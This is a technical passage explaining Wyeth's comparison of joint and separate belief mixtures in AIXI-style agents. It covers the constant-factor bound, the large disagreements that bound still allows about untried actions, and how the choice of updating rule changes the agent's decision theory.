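Wyeth says his proof would have been simpler for Self-AIXI, which has separate mixtures $\xi$ for the environment and $\zeta$ for the policy. Joint AIXI's mixture can fail to match Hutter's without an oracle, but Wyeth observes that joint and separate beliefs agree up to a constant factor when there is one.

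The argument has two halves. First, a program with the oracle can use $\zeta$ to predict actions and $\xi$ to predict percepts. The combined distribution $\xi^\zeta$ is therefore one of the hypotheses in $M^O$, and if its weight is $w$,

$$M^O(h)\ge w\,\xi^{\zeta}(h).$$

Second, the percept predictions of $M^O$ form an environment that $\xi$ contains with some weight $w_1$, and its action predictions form a policy that $\zeta$ contains with some weight $w_2$:

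$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\ge w_1\prod_{i=1}^{t}M^O(e_i\mid h_{<i}a_i),\qquad \zeta(a_{1:t}\,\|\,e_{<t})\ge w_2\prod_{i=1}^{t}M^O(a_i\mid h_{<i}).$$

Multiplying these gives $\xi^\zeta(h)\ge w_1w_2\,M^O(h)$.

An agent with separate beliefs can still learn that its commands carry information about its battery, because $\xi$ includes an environment that takes the commands as input and in which erratic commands indicate a failing battery. This environment gains weight if it predicts the percepts well. An agent with joint beliefs can likewise learn that its actions and its environment have no hidden common cause. Wyeth describes the difference between separate and joint beliefs as essentially an inductive bias.

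The constant can be very large, though. If $w$ and $w_1w_2$ are each $2^{-50}$, either distribution can give a particular history $2^{50}$ times the probability the other does. This matters little over a long life for the histories that the agent actually produces, because the total difference in predictive performance has a fixed limit. But the constant allows almost any disagreement about an action the agent has never taken. One distribution could put the chance of swimming after a jump at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, and if an agent using the second distribution never jumps, it will never collect the evidence that would bring the two estimates closer.

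The rule for updating on the present action can matter just as much. Wyeth and colleagues note that if Self-AIXI left its policy weights unchanged while comparing its options, it would be "a kind of one-step causal decision theorist". In the example with weights of 0.999 and 0.001, that agent would not treat jumping as a sign that it was erratic. If its trusted policy was to swim when in the water, the agent would value jumping at 0.999 and jump, even if that policy had predicted that the agent would stay on the island. If its trusted policy was to sink, the agent would value jumping at 0 and stay.
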